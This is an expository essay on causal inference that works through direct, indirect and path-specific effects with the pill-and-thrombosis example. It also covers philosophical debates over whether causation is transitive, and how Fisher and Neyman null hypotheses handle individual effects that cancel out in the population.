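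In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, which first appeared in 2001, Pearl (2013) says one reason to care about the pill's direct effect on the blood is that researchers can more safely carry it over from one population to another. The direct effect is a more stable biological fact than the total effect, which varies with marital status and anything else that affects the chance of pregnancy.

### Controlled and natural effects

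To measure how much of an effect goes through each path, Pearl compares what would happen to the same individual under different settings. Let $Y_x$ be the value Y would have for an individual under do(X:=x), $Y_{x,m}$ its value under do(X:=x, M:=m), and $M_x$ the value M would have under do(X:=x). The effects of going from X = 0 to X = 1, where E is the population average, are as follows:

- The controlled direct effect at m is $E(Y_{1,m}) - E(Y_{0,m})$. Everyone's mediator is set to the same value m while X changes.
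- The natural direct effect is $E(Y_{1,M_0}) - E(Y_0)$. X changes, but each individual's mediator keeps the value it would have had at X = 0.
- The natural indirect effect is $E(Y_{0,M_1}) - E(Y_0)$. X stays at 0, but each individual's mediator takes the value it would have had at X = 1.

There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding variables constant cannot disable a single arrow from X to Y.

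For the pill, the controlled direct effect is 0.8 per thousand, whether all the women are set to be pregnant or none are. The natural direct effect is the change in risk from giving all the women the pill while leaving 20% of them pregnant, as they would have been without it. Their risk would be 1 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.8, or 0.8 above the risk without the pill. The natural indirect effect is the change in risk from withholding the pill but letting only 4% become pregnant. The risk would then be 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, or 0.8 below the risk without the pill. The two natural effects add up to the total effect of zero.

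*Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) describes natural effects in terms of interventions on arrows. An ordinary intervention sets a variable to one value in every equation where it appears, while an intervention on arrows can supply different values to different equations. For the natural direct effect of the pill, the intervention sends "pill" along the arrow to thrombosis and "no pill" along the arrow to pregnancy. For the natural indirect effect, it does the reverse.

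Some practical decisions call for one of these quantities rather than the total effect. Pearl discusses a drug that causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin, which affects their disease. The manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work if it no longer caused headaches. The relevant quantity is the natural direct effect, in which each patient takes as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. Forcing everyone to take the same dose would not answer the manufacturer's question, because patients also take aspirin for other reasons.

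Discrimination law is another of Pearl's examples. A court asks whether the employer would have made the same decision had the applicant been of a different sex and everything else the same. To see why equal hiring rates don't settle this, suppose that qualified men have a 0.6 chance of being hired and unqualified men a 0.2 chance, and that the employer takes 0.1 off both figures for women. If 50% of the men and 75% of the women are qualified, the hiring rate is 0.4 for both sexes. Sex has no total effect on hiring, but women's better qualifications are concealing a natural direct effect of −0.1. (The numbers are invented.)

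### What it takes to estimate a natural effect

Experimenters can estimate a controlled direct effect by randomising both X and M. Natural effects are harder to estimate, since $Y_{1,M_0}$ combines an outcome under treatment with the mediator value that the same individual would have had without treatment. Once a patient has taken the drug, nobody can observe how much aspirin that patient would have taken without the drug.

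Pearl shows that the problem has a solution if the noise terms are independent. In a model with only X, M and Y, the natural direct effect is then

$$\sum_m \big[E(Y \mid X=1, m) - E(Y \mid X=0, m)\big]\, P(m \mid X=0),$$

a weighted average of the controlled direct effects. The weights come from the distribution of the mediator at X = 0. For the pill this is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.8.

The formula assumes that the mediator's value under one treatment is independent of the outcome under the other treatment with the mediator set to a fixed value. As Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen point out, testing this would require knowing how one individual responds to two conflicting treatments at once. This may be possible for special systems such as the logic gates in a digital circuit, but in general no experiment can do it. A claim that two natural effects cancel therefore depends on this assumption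 as well as on the randomised trial that found no total effect.

Pearl extends the method to any chosen path. Suppose that X affects a second mediator W as well as M, that M affects W, and that X influences Y only through M and W. To isolate the path X → M → W → Y when X changes from 0 to 1:

1. Let M respond to the change in X.
2. In W's equation, use the new value of M but keep X at 0.
3. In Y's equation, use the new value of W but keep M at the value it had when X was 0.

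The resulting change in Y is the path-specific effect. In a linear model, it is the product of the three coefficients along the path, multiplied by the change in X. In a nonlinear model, the data may not determine the effect even if all the noise terms are independent, because the calculation uses two values of M for the same individual, one in W's equation and the other in Y's.

### Why direct and indirect effects need not add up

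In the pill example the risk from the pill is the same for pregnant women as for others. If the two factors interact, the natural effects no longer have to add up to the total effect. One can see this by splitting the total effect into two steps:

$$E(Y_1) - E(Y_0) = \big[E(Y_{1,M_0}) - E(Y_0)\big] + \big[E(Y_1) - E(Y_{1,M_0})\big].$$

The first bracket is the natural direct effect. The second is the effect of changing the mediator from $M_0$ to $M_1$ with X held at 1. The natural indirect effect is the effect of the same change with X held at 0. In a linear model these last two effects are equal, but with an interaction they can differ, because the mediator can matter more at one value of X than at the other.

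Suppose that the pill is especially dangerous during pregnancy, so that the risk per thousand is

$$1 + 0.6X + 5M + 5XM.$$

The probabilities of pregnancy are as before. The average risk is still 2 without the pill, and with the pill it is 1 + 0.6 + 10 × 0.04 = 2. The table compares the two versions.

| Effect of the pill on risk per thousand | No interaction | With interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect, nobody pregnant | 0.8 | 0.6 |
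| Controlled direct effect, everybody pregnant | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Natural direct effect | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Natural indirect effect | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Sum of the natural effects | 0 | 0.8 |
| Total effect | 0 | 0 |

With the interaction, the total effect is zero although the natural effects do not cancel. The natural effects can also cancel when the total effect is not zero. If the coefficient of X were −0.2 instead of 0.6, the natural effects would be 0.8 and −0.8, but the pill would lower the overall risk by 0.8. In nonlinear models, then, checking whether the natural direct and indirect effects are equal and opposite is not enough to determine whether the total effect is zero.

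The sum of the natural direct and indirect effects can differ from the total effect by as much as the total effect itself. Weinberger mentions a case in which either path alone would produce the outcome. If X switches on M, and Y occurs when either X or M is on, the natural direct and indirect effects are each 1, but the total effect is also 1, so adding them counts the same outcome twice. An example from Pearl shows the opposite. A patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the treatment works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the patient would have taken no aspirin without treatment. If aspirin alone does nothing, the natural indirect effect is also zero, even though the treatment cures the patient.

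Pearl shows that, in general, the total effect of going from 0 to 1 equals the natural direct effect of going from 0 to 1 minus the natural indirect effect of going from 1 back to 0. In the version of the pill example with an interaction, the direct and indirect effects are both 1.6, so the total effect is 0. Weinberger suggests treating a path-specific effect as the effect that a particular change in X would have if only that path transmitted it. On this view, there is no reason to expect path-specific effects to be separate portions of a total.

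### The dispute over holding pregnancy fixed

Philosophers first argued about the pill in terms of conditional probabilities. Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, proposed that C causes E if and only if C raises the probability of E in every situation where the other causes of E are held fixed. For instance, if smokers exercise a great deal, they may have no more heart disease than non-smokers. The harm from smoking appears when one compares smokers with non-smokers separately among people who exercise and among people who don't.

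Cartwright made an exception for factors that C causes. Suppose smoking causes lung cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs. Among people with the same amount of tar, smokers would be at no greater risk than non-smokers, so holding tar fixed would hide the effect of smoking. The exception also applies to pregnancy, so under this rule the pill does not cause thrombosis with the invented numbers.

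But Cartwright admitted that the exception was too broad, since it covers a factor even on occasions when something other than C produced it. For example, many women on the pill would not have become pregnant without it. According to Weinberger, Cartwright later argued that one should hold pregnancy fixed for the women in whom the pill was not what prevented it. In the invented example, these are the 84 women in every 100 for whom the pill adds 0.8 per thousand to the risk. On Cartwright's later view, averaging over them and the other women obscures the pill's true causal role.

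Ellery Eells, the main opponent of this view, argued that one should never hold a mediator fixed, only the mediator's other causes, such as whether a woman is sexually active. He accepted that the pill affects both pregnancy and the blood, and that both affect thrombosis, but denied that in any one population the pill is relevant to thrombosis in two ways.

In Eells's main counterexample, as Weinberger recounts it, your call makes my phone ring in 90% of cases, and I pick it up. In the other 10%, a device makes the phone ring whether or not you call. If the device happened to go off every time in a run of calls, Cartwright's rule would have us hold the ringing fixed, because your call never produced it. We would then conclude that calling is irrelevant to my picking up, even though in a representative sample it raises the probability that I pick up by 0.9.

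The telephone example is a good argument against using Cartwright's rule to find the total effect. An experiment that randomised calls would find the difference of 0.9, just as a trial of the pill would find no difference in thrombosis. But the example does not show that the pill affects thrombosis in only one way. Weinberger thinks both sides were wrong to look for different groups of women in whom the pill acts through different paths. There may be no such groups, because if chance alone decides which of several similar women become pregnant, the pill has the same effect on the probability of pregnancy for all of them.

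Path-specific effects avoid the problem because they don't require sorting the women. The natural direct effect describes what would happen if all of them took the pill but each became pregnant or not as she would have without it. With the invented numbers, it is an extra 0.8 per thousand for each woman, including the 16 in every 100 whose pregnancies the pill would prevent.

### Net and component effects

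Hitchcock thinks the question "Does the pill cause thrombosis?" has no single answer because it conflates several causal relations. He distinguishes the pill's component effect along each path from its net effect, by analogy with component and net forces in Newtonian mechanics. One component effect promotes thrombosis and the other prevents it.

Whether the net effect or the effect along a single path matters depends on the decision. Hitchcock imagines a woman, Carla, who is likely to become pregnant but refuses the pill for fear of thrombosis. If the pill lowers her overall risk, her reasoning is mistaken, because her decision should depend on the net effect. If the two paths cancelled exactly, thrombosis would give her no reason to take the pill or to avoid it. A manufacturer who refused to develop a safer pill because the existing one already prevents thrombosis on balance would also be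 reasoning badly. With the invented numbers, a pill that prevented pregnancy equally well without affecting the blood would reduce the risk from 2 per thousand to 1.2.

Weinberger accepts the distinction but objects that Hitchcock doesn't explain how component effects are related to the net effect. In some models a component effect is a controlled direct effect, which is defined separately for each value of the mediator. This causes no trouble when the pill adds 0.8 for everyone. In the version with an interaction, the effect is 0.6 or 5.6 depending on the mediator's value, and Hitchcock doesn't say which to use. Pearl's definition uses the values the mediator would have had without the pill, which the model itself determines.

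The size of the direct effect still depends on the direction of the comparison. A woman who has not taken the pill may ask what it would have done to her if it had not affected her chance of pregnancy. A woman who has taken it may ask what would have happened if she had not taken it but had kept the same low chance of pregnancy. In the version with an interaction, the pill's direct effect in the same population is to add 1.6 per thousand in the first comparison and 0.8 in the second.

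### Whether to draw the arrow

When the paths cancel and the graph leaves out the mediator, Weinberger calls it "non-obvious" whether there should still be an arrow from X to Y if X has no net effect in the population under study but would have one in others. He writes as if the arrow belonged there, but adds that his argument does not depend on this choice. If the arrow is included, the effect estimated from the data is correctly zero, whereas leaving it out means there is no effect to estimate.

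In the graph that includes pregnancy, the arrow from the pill to thrombosis passes every test in the previous section, because the pill changes the risk when pregnancy is held fixed. In the graph with only the pill and thrombosis, the tests give different results. The pill is not a direct cause in Woodward's sense relative to these two variables, because no intervention on it changes the distribution of thrombosis. Causal minimality also rules out the arrow. But under the functional reading, the arrow stays if, for some women, whether they take the pill determines whether they develop thrombosis.

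The linear model gives a different result on the functional reading. Removing M leaves the equation Y := 3$N_M$ + $N_Y$. X does not appear in it, so only the permissive reading should give an arrow from X to Y.

Leaving the arrow out is harmless if the graph is used only for the population in which the paths cancel, but risky if it is used for other populations. Among women who would not become pregnant anyway, for example, the hypothetical pill adds 0.8 per thousand to the risk of thrombosis, but a graph with no arrow from the pill to thrombosis would imply that it adds nothing.

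## Chains in which each step has an effect but the whole does not

An effect can also vanish when there is only one path. Suppose a lamp has a dim setting (X = 0) and a bright one (X = 1), and the power is out a tenth of the time. The brightness M is 0 when the power is out and 1 + X otherwise. A light sensor reads Y = 1 if the brightness is at least 1, and Y = 0 if not. The graph is the chain X → M → Y, and these invented numbers give the following probabilities:

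| Intervention | M = 0 | M = 1 | M = 2 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do(X:=0) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| do(X:=1) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| do(M:=0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| do(M:=1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| do(M:=2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

X has a total effect on M, and M has a total effect on Y, but X has none on Y. The switch only moves the brightness between 1 and 2, and the sensor only distinguishes zero from nonzero values. X has no unit-level effect on Y either, because on any given occasion the sensor reads the same at both switch settings.

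Pearl, Glymour and Jewell's *Causal Inference in Statistics* (2016) gives a chain with the same structure. It calls the chain "pathological" and says that such cases are a small share of those a researcher will meet, but gives no count. It also dismisses the exclusive-or of X and a fair coin as too rare to matter, because that case requires exact probabilities. The lamp example does not, since the setting would make no difference to the sensor whether the power were out 1% or 50% of the time.

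When two paths cancel, holding M fixed restores the effect of X, but in this chain it would only cut X off from Y. McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, defines a contributing cause as one that changes Y when the variables off some directed path are held at suitable values, and notes that X does not meet even that definition in chains like this one. The chain has no variables off the path to hold. To give the switch an effect, one would have to change an equation, for instance by fitting a sensor that needs a brightness of 2.

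The same problem arises in medicine when a drug's effect on an intermediate measure is known but its effect on patients is not. Finasteride lowers the level of a hormone that contributes to baldness. That alone did not show that it would regrow hair, because the hormone might have stayed above the level at which hair begins to recover. Merck had to run a trial to find out that the drug did regrow hair.

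### How the two steps combine

In a chain X → M → Y with independent noise terms,

$$P(Y=y \mid do(X:=x)) = \sum_m P(Y=y \mid do(M:=m))\, P(M=m \mid do(X:=x)).$$

This follows from the truncated factorisation, because M is Y's only parent.

Now put the probabilities P(Y=y | do(M:=m)) in a matrix A, with a row for each value of Y and a column for each value of M. Let d be the vector of changes in M's probabilities when X goes from x to x′. The change in Y's distribution is then the product Ad. For the lamp, with Y = 0 in the top row,

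$$A d = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -0.9 \\ 0.9 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The null space of A is the set of vectors that A maps to zero. X has no total effect on Y exactly when d lies in the null space of A for every pair of settings of X.

In the lamp example this happens because two columns of A are identical, but it can also happen when all the columns differ. Suppose a sensor reads 1 with probability 0.2 in low light, 0.4 in medium light and 0.6 in bright light. One setting of the lamp always gives medium light, and the other gives low or bright light with equal probability. The sensor reads 1 with probability 0.4 at either setting, since 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. This version depends on the exact numbers. If the probability in bright light were 0.7, the probability at the second setting would be 0.45.

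### Chains that must transmit an effect

If M has only two values, an unconfounded chain whose links both have total effects must have a total effect overall. Any increase in the probability that M = 1 is an equal decrease in the probability that M = 0, so d = (−δ, δ) for some number δ. Writing $a_0$ and $a_1$ for the two columns of A,

$$A d = \delta\,(a_1 - a_0).$$

Since X affects M, δ is not zero for some pair of settings of X. Since M affects Y, the columns differ. The product therefore isn't zero, however many values X and Y have.

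If Y also has two values, the effects multiply. If X raises the probability that M = 1 by 0.3, and M raises the probability that Y = 1 by 0.5, then X raises the probability that Y = 1 by 0.15. The same is true of longer chains of two-valued variables, but the effect can become very small. Five links with an effect of 0.5 each give a total effect of about 0.03, which a modest trial could easily miss.

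Becker, Geiger and Meek (2013) prove a broader result about independence in *Perfect Tree-like Markovian Distributions*. If two-valued variables have a distribution that factorises along an undirected tree, and every combination of values has positive probability, then the only independencies are those the tree implies. The same is true of normal variables. They give counterexamples for directed trees in which arrows may meet at a variable. The exclusive-or shows why the result can fail there, because X and the coin both point into Y, yet X alone has no effect on Y's distribution. Such an arrow could not be a link in the argument above, which requires each link to have a total effect.

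The argument also fails if M and Y have a hidden common cause. Suppose half of a population is ill. Half of the ill take a certain tablet with or without a reminder, while the healthy take it only if they get a reminder. The tablet cures the ill and does nothing for the healthy. Sending everyone a reminder (X) raises the share who take the tablet (M) from 25% to 75%. Giving everyone the tablet, rather than no one, raises the share who are well (Y) from 50% to 100%. Multiplying these effects predicts that the reminder will raise the share who are well by 25 percentage points. The actual gain is zero, with 75% well either way, because the reminder only changes whether healthy people take the tablet.

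In a linear chain, the whole has an effect if each step does. Setting c = 0 in the linear model of the previous section removes the direct arrow from X to Y. Changing X from x to x′ then shifts every individual's Y by ab(x′ − x), where a and b are the coefficients of the two links. If a and b are both non-zero, the median of Y shifts by the same non-zero amount, so X has a total effect on Y. A hidden common cause of M and Y does not change this result, because setting X leaves the joint distribution of the noise terms unchanged.

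### When M has more values than Y

If M has more values than Y, there is always some change in M's distribution that leaves Y's distribution alone:

1. A has more columns than rows, so its columns are linearly dependent. Some non-zero vector z therefore satisfies Az = 0.
2. Each column of A is a probability distribution and sums to 1, so the entries of Az have the same sum as the entries of z. That sum must be zero, which means that z adds as much probability to some values of M as it takes from others.
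3. Take any distribution q that gives every value of M a positive probability. For a small enough positive number ε, q + εz has no negative entries and is also a distribution.
4. Let M have distribution q when X = 0 and q + εz when X = 1. Y has the distribution Aq in both cases.

So for any such A, one can construct an X that affects M but not Y. But a particular X may well change M in some other direction and affect Y.

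Information theorists have studied how to build such chains on purpose. *Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints* (Asoodeh, Diaz and colleagues, 2015) models a private trait that influences some data, whose owner wants to publish a version that reveals something about the data but nothing about the trait. The paper shows that this is possible exactly when the trait's conditional distributions, one for each value of the data, are linearly dependent. This is the null-space condition with the ends of the chain swapped, which is valid because independence is symmetric. The owner can therefore always publish such a version if the data have more possible values than the trait, but cannot if the data have only two possible values and are correlated with the trait.

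*On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation* (Rassouli and Gündüz, 2017) gives an example in which the trait has two values and the data have four. The joint probabilities imply that the data take their first value about 32% of the time under one value of the trait and 65% under the other, so the trait makes a large difference to the data. The best publishing rule chooses among three outputs partly at random. The outputs have probabilities of about 0.698, 0.154 and 0.148 whatever the trait is, yet the output carries about 0.91 of the 1.75 bits of information in the data.

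No such rule exists if the trait and the data are jointly normal and correlated, and the owner uses only the data. Rassouli and Gündüz show that such a rule is possible if the owner can also use the trait. For example, if M := 2X + N, the owner could publish M − 2X. But this adds an arrow from the trait to the published version, and the effects along the two paths cancel.

### The dog bite and the boulder

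Philosophers know this problem as the question of whether causation is transitive, meaning that if one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first must also cause the third. Causation is transitive by definition in David Lewis's theory, because one event causes another if they are connected by a chain of events in which each would not have occurred without the one before.

Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, uses two stories to argue that causation is not transitive. The first comes from Michael McDermott. A right-handed terrorist must press a button at noon to set off a bomb. A dog bites his right hand, so he presses the button with his left, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused him to press with his left hand, and pressing with his left hand caused the explosion, but hardly anyone would say the bite caused the explosion.

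Let X be 1 if the dog bites, let M be 0 for no press, 1 for the right hand and 2 for the left, and let Y be 1 if the bomb explodes. With these letters, Hitchcock's equations are

$$X := 1, \qquad M := 1 + X, \qquad Y := \min(M, 1).$$

M varies with X, and Y varies with M, but Y = min(1 + X, 1), which is 1 for either value of X. Hitchcock calls this a "failure of composition." The lamp example has the same structure once the power cuts are removed. The two causal claims also rely on different comparisons. The bite made the man use his left hand rather than his right, while the explosion required him to use his left hand rather than neither.

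In the second story, from a draft by Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the duck and the duck saved the hiker, but the boulder didn't save the hiker. If X is 1 when the boulder falls, M is 1 when the hiker ducks and Y is 1 when the hiker survives, then

$$M := X, \qquad Y := \max(1 - X, M).$$

The boulder example is a case of path cancellation. All its variables are binary, so the effect could not have vanished along a single unconfounded chain. There is a second path because X also appears in Y's equation. The boulder endangers the hiker as well as prompting the duck. If we set M to 0, so the hiker does not duck, the boulder's fall is fatal.

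*Causes and Explanations*, by Halpern and Pearl, gives a medical example in which one dose of a medicine cures Billy and two doses kill him. He gets a dose on Tuesday only if he did not get one on Monday. Monday's dose prevents Tuesday's, and the absence of Tuesday's dose keeps him alive, but he would also have lived without Monday's dose because he would have received only Tuesday's. The graph also has a direct path from Monday's dose to Billy's survival, since Monday's dose makes another dose lethal.

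*Why so? or Why no?* (2009), which applies causal models to database queries, finds that causation as the paper defines it is not transitive in general, but is transitive when the intermediate variable is the only connection between the first variable and the last. The boulder and Billy examples are consistent with this. The dog bite example shows that such a rule cannot hold for every variable with three values.

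These stories concern single events, whereas the lamp, the tablet and the published data concern distributions. The lamp example proves that total effects are not transitive, so that point is not in dispute. The philosophical argument is about whether one particular event caused another, which can be true even when there is no total effect.

### Whether to keep causation transitive

Lewis wanted causation to be transitive so that his account could handle cases with a backup cause. In a standard example, a trainee assassin shoots and kills a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee doesn't. The trainee's shot causes the death, even though the victim would have died anyway. Transitivity gives this result because the bullet would not have been in flight without the shot, and the victim would not have died without that bullet, since the supervisor had already held back.

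Hitchcock gets the same answer without transitivity. A directed path from X to Y is active if changing X would change Y when the variables on the other directed paths from X to Y are held at their actual values. One event causes another if an active path connects them in an appropriate model. If we hold fixed that the supervisor did not shoot, the victim's death depends on the trainee's shot, so that path is active. The dog bite case has only one path, so there is nothing to hold fixed, and the path is inactive because the explosion doesn't depend on the bite. In the boulder story, neither path is active.

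He adds that a defender of transitivity must hold that our intuition is strangely uneven. We readily see that the trainee caused the death, although the chain includes an event nobody mentions, yet we supposedly miss the causation in the dog-bite story, where every link is described.

L. A. Paul keeps transitivity by denying that the dog-bite story contains a chain. On this view, the bite caused one aspect of the event, that the press was left-handed, while the explosion resulted from another, that it was a press of the button. Hitchcock treats this as a proposal about how to describe the equations and sees little reason to adopt it, since the boulder is a counterexample of a different kind. Paul's distinction correctly identifies where the influence stops, but it preserves only a way of talking about causes, and the bite still has no effect on the explosion.

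According to *Causes and Explanations*, Hall responds by distinguishing causation as production, which is transitive, from causation as dependence, which is not. Total effects are a form of dependence. Others build transitivity into the definition, as in the NESS account, on which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) treats the lack of transitivity in an earlier formal version of that account as an error. Anyone who adopts a transitive definition must either accept that the bite caused the explosion or deny that one of the two links is causal.

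### Coarser and finer variables

Whether each link has an effect can depend on how finely we describe M. If M records only whether the lamp is lit, X no longer affects M, because the lamp is lit 90% of the time at both settings. Likewise, the bite has no effect on whether the terrorist presses the button. The lack of an overall effect is then no longer puzzling. The coarser variable also loses no information about M's effect on Y, because the merged values have identical columns in A.

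Other groupings make interventions on M ambiguous. If M records only whether the press was left-handed, for example, setting M to "not left-handed" could mean using the right hand, in which case the bomb explodes, or neither hand, in which case it doesn't. The unreliable sensor has no harmless grouping, because low, medium and bright light each give a different probability of Y = 1. An unnecessarily fine description therefore can't explain why transitivity fails in that example.

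Splitting M into separate variables for the two hands creates a different problem. If the bite prevents a right-handed press and separately causes a left-handed one, the graph has two paths from the bite to the explosion. Holding the right hand fixed at "no press" then makes the path through the left hand active, so the bite counts as a cause. Hitchcock rejects this model because it implies that an unbitten terrorist who did not use his right hand would not have used his left either, which there is no reason to believe. McDonald's requirement that different variables represent distinct things also counts against the model, because using one hand rather than the other at noon is a single choice and belongs in a single variable.

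Whether X has a total effect on Y also depends on which values X and Y can take. If the dog might also have mauled the terrorist so badly that he could not press anything, X has a third value at which the bomb does not explode, so X has a total effect. Hitchcock accepts that someone who took this possibility seriously could call the bite, as opposed to a mauling, a cause of the explosion. In Billy's case, Halpern and Pearl use an outcome with four values, which distinguishes being well by Tuesday morning from being well only by Wednesday. Monday's dose affects that outcome, but not the coarser outcome of whether he lives.

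The boulder is the most awkward case for Hitchcock's own account. Suppose we add a variable B for whether the boulder reaches a point one metre from the hiker's head, when it is too late to duck. If we hold B at 1 and set X to 0, the boulder never falls but is still about to hit the hiker, who has had no warning. The hiker dies, so the path through ducking is now active and the fall counts as having saved the hiker's life. Hitchcock replies that the model is inappropriate because this possibility is too far-fetched. That may be right, but it makes the verdict depend on a judgement about which possibilities to take seriously. The hiker survives whether X is set to 0 or 1, so the total effect of the fall is the same with or without B in the model.

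## Effects on individuals that leave the population unchanged

The lamp switch and the boulder make no difference to the outcome in any individual case. The exclusive-or of X and a fair coin is different, because X changes the outcome in every case and still has no total effect. Peters and colleagues imagine someone who will win $10,000 by correctly predicting a coin toss. Let X be 1 for a guess of heads and 0 for tails, let N be 1 if the coin lands tails and 0 if it lands heads, and let Y be 1 for a win. Then

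$$Y := X \oplus N,$$

where ⊕ is exclusive-or, which equals 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same.

| Coin | Y if X = 0 (tails) | Y if X = 1 (heads) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads (N = 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Tails (N = 1) | 1 | 0 |

If the coin is fair, P(Y=1 | do(X:=x)) is 1/2 for both values of x, so neither guess is better. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish two effects. The interventional effect of guessing heads rather than tails is zero. The counterfactual effect, for someone who guessed heads and lost, is $10,000, because that person would have won by guessing tails.

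The balance holds only for a perfectly fair coin. If N is 1 with probability 0.5 + e, then

$$P(Y=1 \mid do(X:=0)) = 0.5 + e, \qquad P(Y=1 \mid do(X:=1)) = 0.5 - e,$$

and X has an effect of size 2e. When e is 0.01, an experiment would need about 10,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, even though X makes a difference to every one of them.

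### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

In the alternative model Y := N, the guess is irrelevant and the player wins if the coin lands tails. In both models, when nobody intervenes, Y equals 1 with probability 1/2 and is independent of X. Setting X doesn't change the distribution of Y in either model, and setting Y doesn't change X. Therefore, no observational or experimental data on X and Y alone could favour one model over the other.

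Peters and colleagues explain the difference by treating the noise as a choice among functions. When X and Y are binary, an individual's Y can depend on X in only four ways: Y is always 0, Y is always 1, Y equals X, or Y equals 1 − X. In the exclusive-or model, Y equals X for half of the individuals and 1 − X for the other half. In the model Y := N, Y is always 0 for half and always 1 for the other half. In both models, half of the population has Y = 1 whether X is set to 0 or 1.

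Two models are interventionally equivalent if their distributions match both with and without interventions. They are counterfactually equivalent if they also imply the same thing about what would have happened to particular individuals. The exclusive-or model and Y := N are interventionally but not counterfactually equivalent.

Assuming causal minimality removes the arrow from the exclusive-or model, but two models that satisfy it can still imply different effects on individuals. Peters and colleagues give an example, shown here with different letters. X and W are fair coin tosses with values 0 and 1, and N is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. If X and W differ, Y copies W when N = 0 and copies X otherwise. If X and W are equal, Y is N in the first model and 2 − N in the second. Since N and 2 − N have the same distribution, every intervention gives the same distribution in both models.

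Suppose X = 1, W = 0 and Y = 0. Y equals W, so N must be 0. If X had been 0, Y would have been 0 under the first model and 2 under the second. Both models have the same graph, with arrows from X and W to Y, so the graph can't settle the question either.

### Three hypotheses of no effect

The claim that a treatment has no effect can mean at least three things. As before, $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ are an individual's outcomes with and without the treatment.

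- **The sharp null** is that $Y_1 = Y_0$ for every individual. The statistician Ronald Fisher tested this hypothesis.
- **The distributional null** is that $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ have the same distribution across the population. This is the absence of a total effect, if X has only two settings.
- **The average null** is that $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ have the same mean. Jerzy Neyman, another founder of modern statistics, tested this one.

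The sharp null implies the distributional null, which implies the average null (if the means exist). With a binary outcome, as in the pill example, the distributional and average nulls are equivalent.

In the earlier example Y := X·N with normal noise, Y has mean 0 and variance x² under do(X:=x). Changing X from 1 to 3 leaves the mean at 0 but makes the variance nine times as large. Changing X from 1 to −1 reverses the sign of every individual's Y without changing the distribution, much as in the exclusive-or model.

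| Model and comparison | Sharp null | Distributional null | Average null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y := N, X = 0 or 1 | True | True | True |
| Y := X ⊕ N with a fair coin, X = 0 or 1 | False | True | True |
| Y := X·N, X = 1 or −1 | False | True | True |
| Y := X·N, X = 1 or 3 | False | False | True |
| Y := X ⊕ N with P(N = 1) = 0.6, X = 0 or 1 | False | False | False |

According to *A Closer Look at Testing the "No-Treatment-Effect" Hypothesis in a Comparative Experiment* (2015), Neyman apparently saw less practical use in detecting effects on individuals if the average effect was zero. That view is reasonable if everybody must get the same treatment and only the average matters, but less so if doctors might later learn which patients benefit.

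### What a randomised trial can show

Fisher's randomisation test assumes the sharp null, under which each person would have had the same outcome in the other group. The experimenter can therefore reshuffle the treatment labels and recalculate the difference between the groups. If few reshuffles give a difference as large as the observed one, the experimenter rejects the sharp null.

If the people in a trial are a random sample from a large population, a test of the sharp null cannot detect the exclusive-or effect. The exclusive-or model and Y := N produce data with exactly the same distribution, so any test rejects equally often under both, however many people take part.

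Suppose the effects balance exactly among the people in the trial, so that a treatment helps 50 of 100 people and harms the other 50. Experimenters treat 50 people at random. If the treatment helps h of them, those h people do well and it harms the other 50 − h. The control group then contains the remaining h people whom the treatment would have harmed, and they do well because they went untreated. Both groups therefore always have h good outcomes, and Fisher's test never rejects.

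Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026), in *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null*, prove a more general result for binary outcomes. If the treatment helps as many participants as it harms, and half of all participants receive it at random, Fisher's test based on the difference in means rejects no more often than its stated error rate. The same holds if experimenters pair the participants and toss a coin within each pair. A researcher testing the average null can therefore treat a rejection as evidence of an average effect, but the test has no useful power to detect individual effects that cancel out on average.

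The guarantee doesn't extend to all outcomes with more than two values. For some of them, Fisher's test can reject too often when the average effect is zero. *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* (2018) explains that the average null doesn't determine how each person would have responded in the other group, so there is no single correct way to fill in the missing outcomes.

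A test of the sharp null can miss an effect that a test of the average null finds, even though the sharp null must be false whenever the average null is false. Ding (2014), in *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference*, simulated 1,000 randomisations of 100 people, 70 of whom received a treatment that raised the average outcome by about 0.1 and made outcomes more variable. Neyman's test rejected the average null 70 times, but Fisher's test rejected the sharp null only 8 times. Fisher's test, with the difference in means as its statistic, overestimated the sampling variation because the larger group had the more variable outcomes. Failing to reject the sharp null is therefore weak evidence that nobody responded.

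A trial can still show that a treatment affected somebody, because otherwise the outcome distributions in its two arms would be the same. If the distributions differ by more than a shift, as when X goes from 1 to 3 in Y := X·N, the effect cannot be the same for everyone. A test that compares spreads would detect the difference in this example even though the means are equal.

Giving the same patient both treatments, one after the other, would reveal the exclusive-or effect if N stayed the same. But the patient may have recovered in the meantime, as Peters and colleagues point out, or the first treatment may have lasting effects. If N is redrawn at random each time, the second result gives no information about how the patient would have responded to that treatment the first time.

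### How many people X could be helping

A trial cannot show how many people X helps, but it can put bounds on the number. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, use linear programming to derive these bounds for a binary outcome. For the fair-coin example, deriving them takes only a little algebra.

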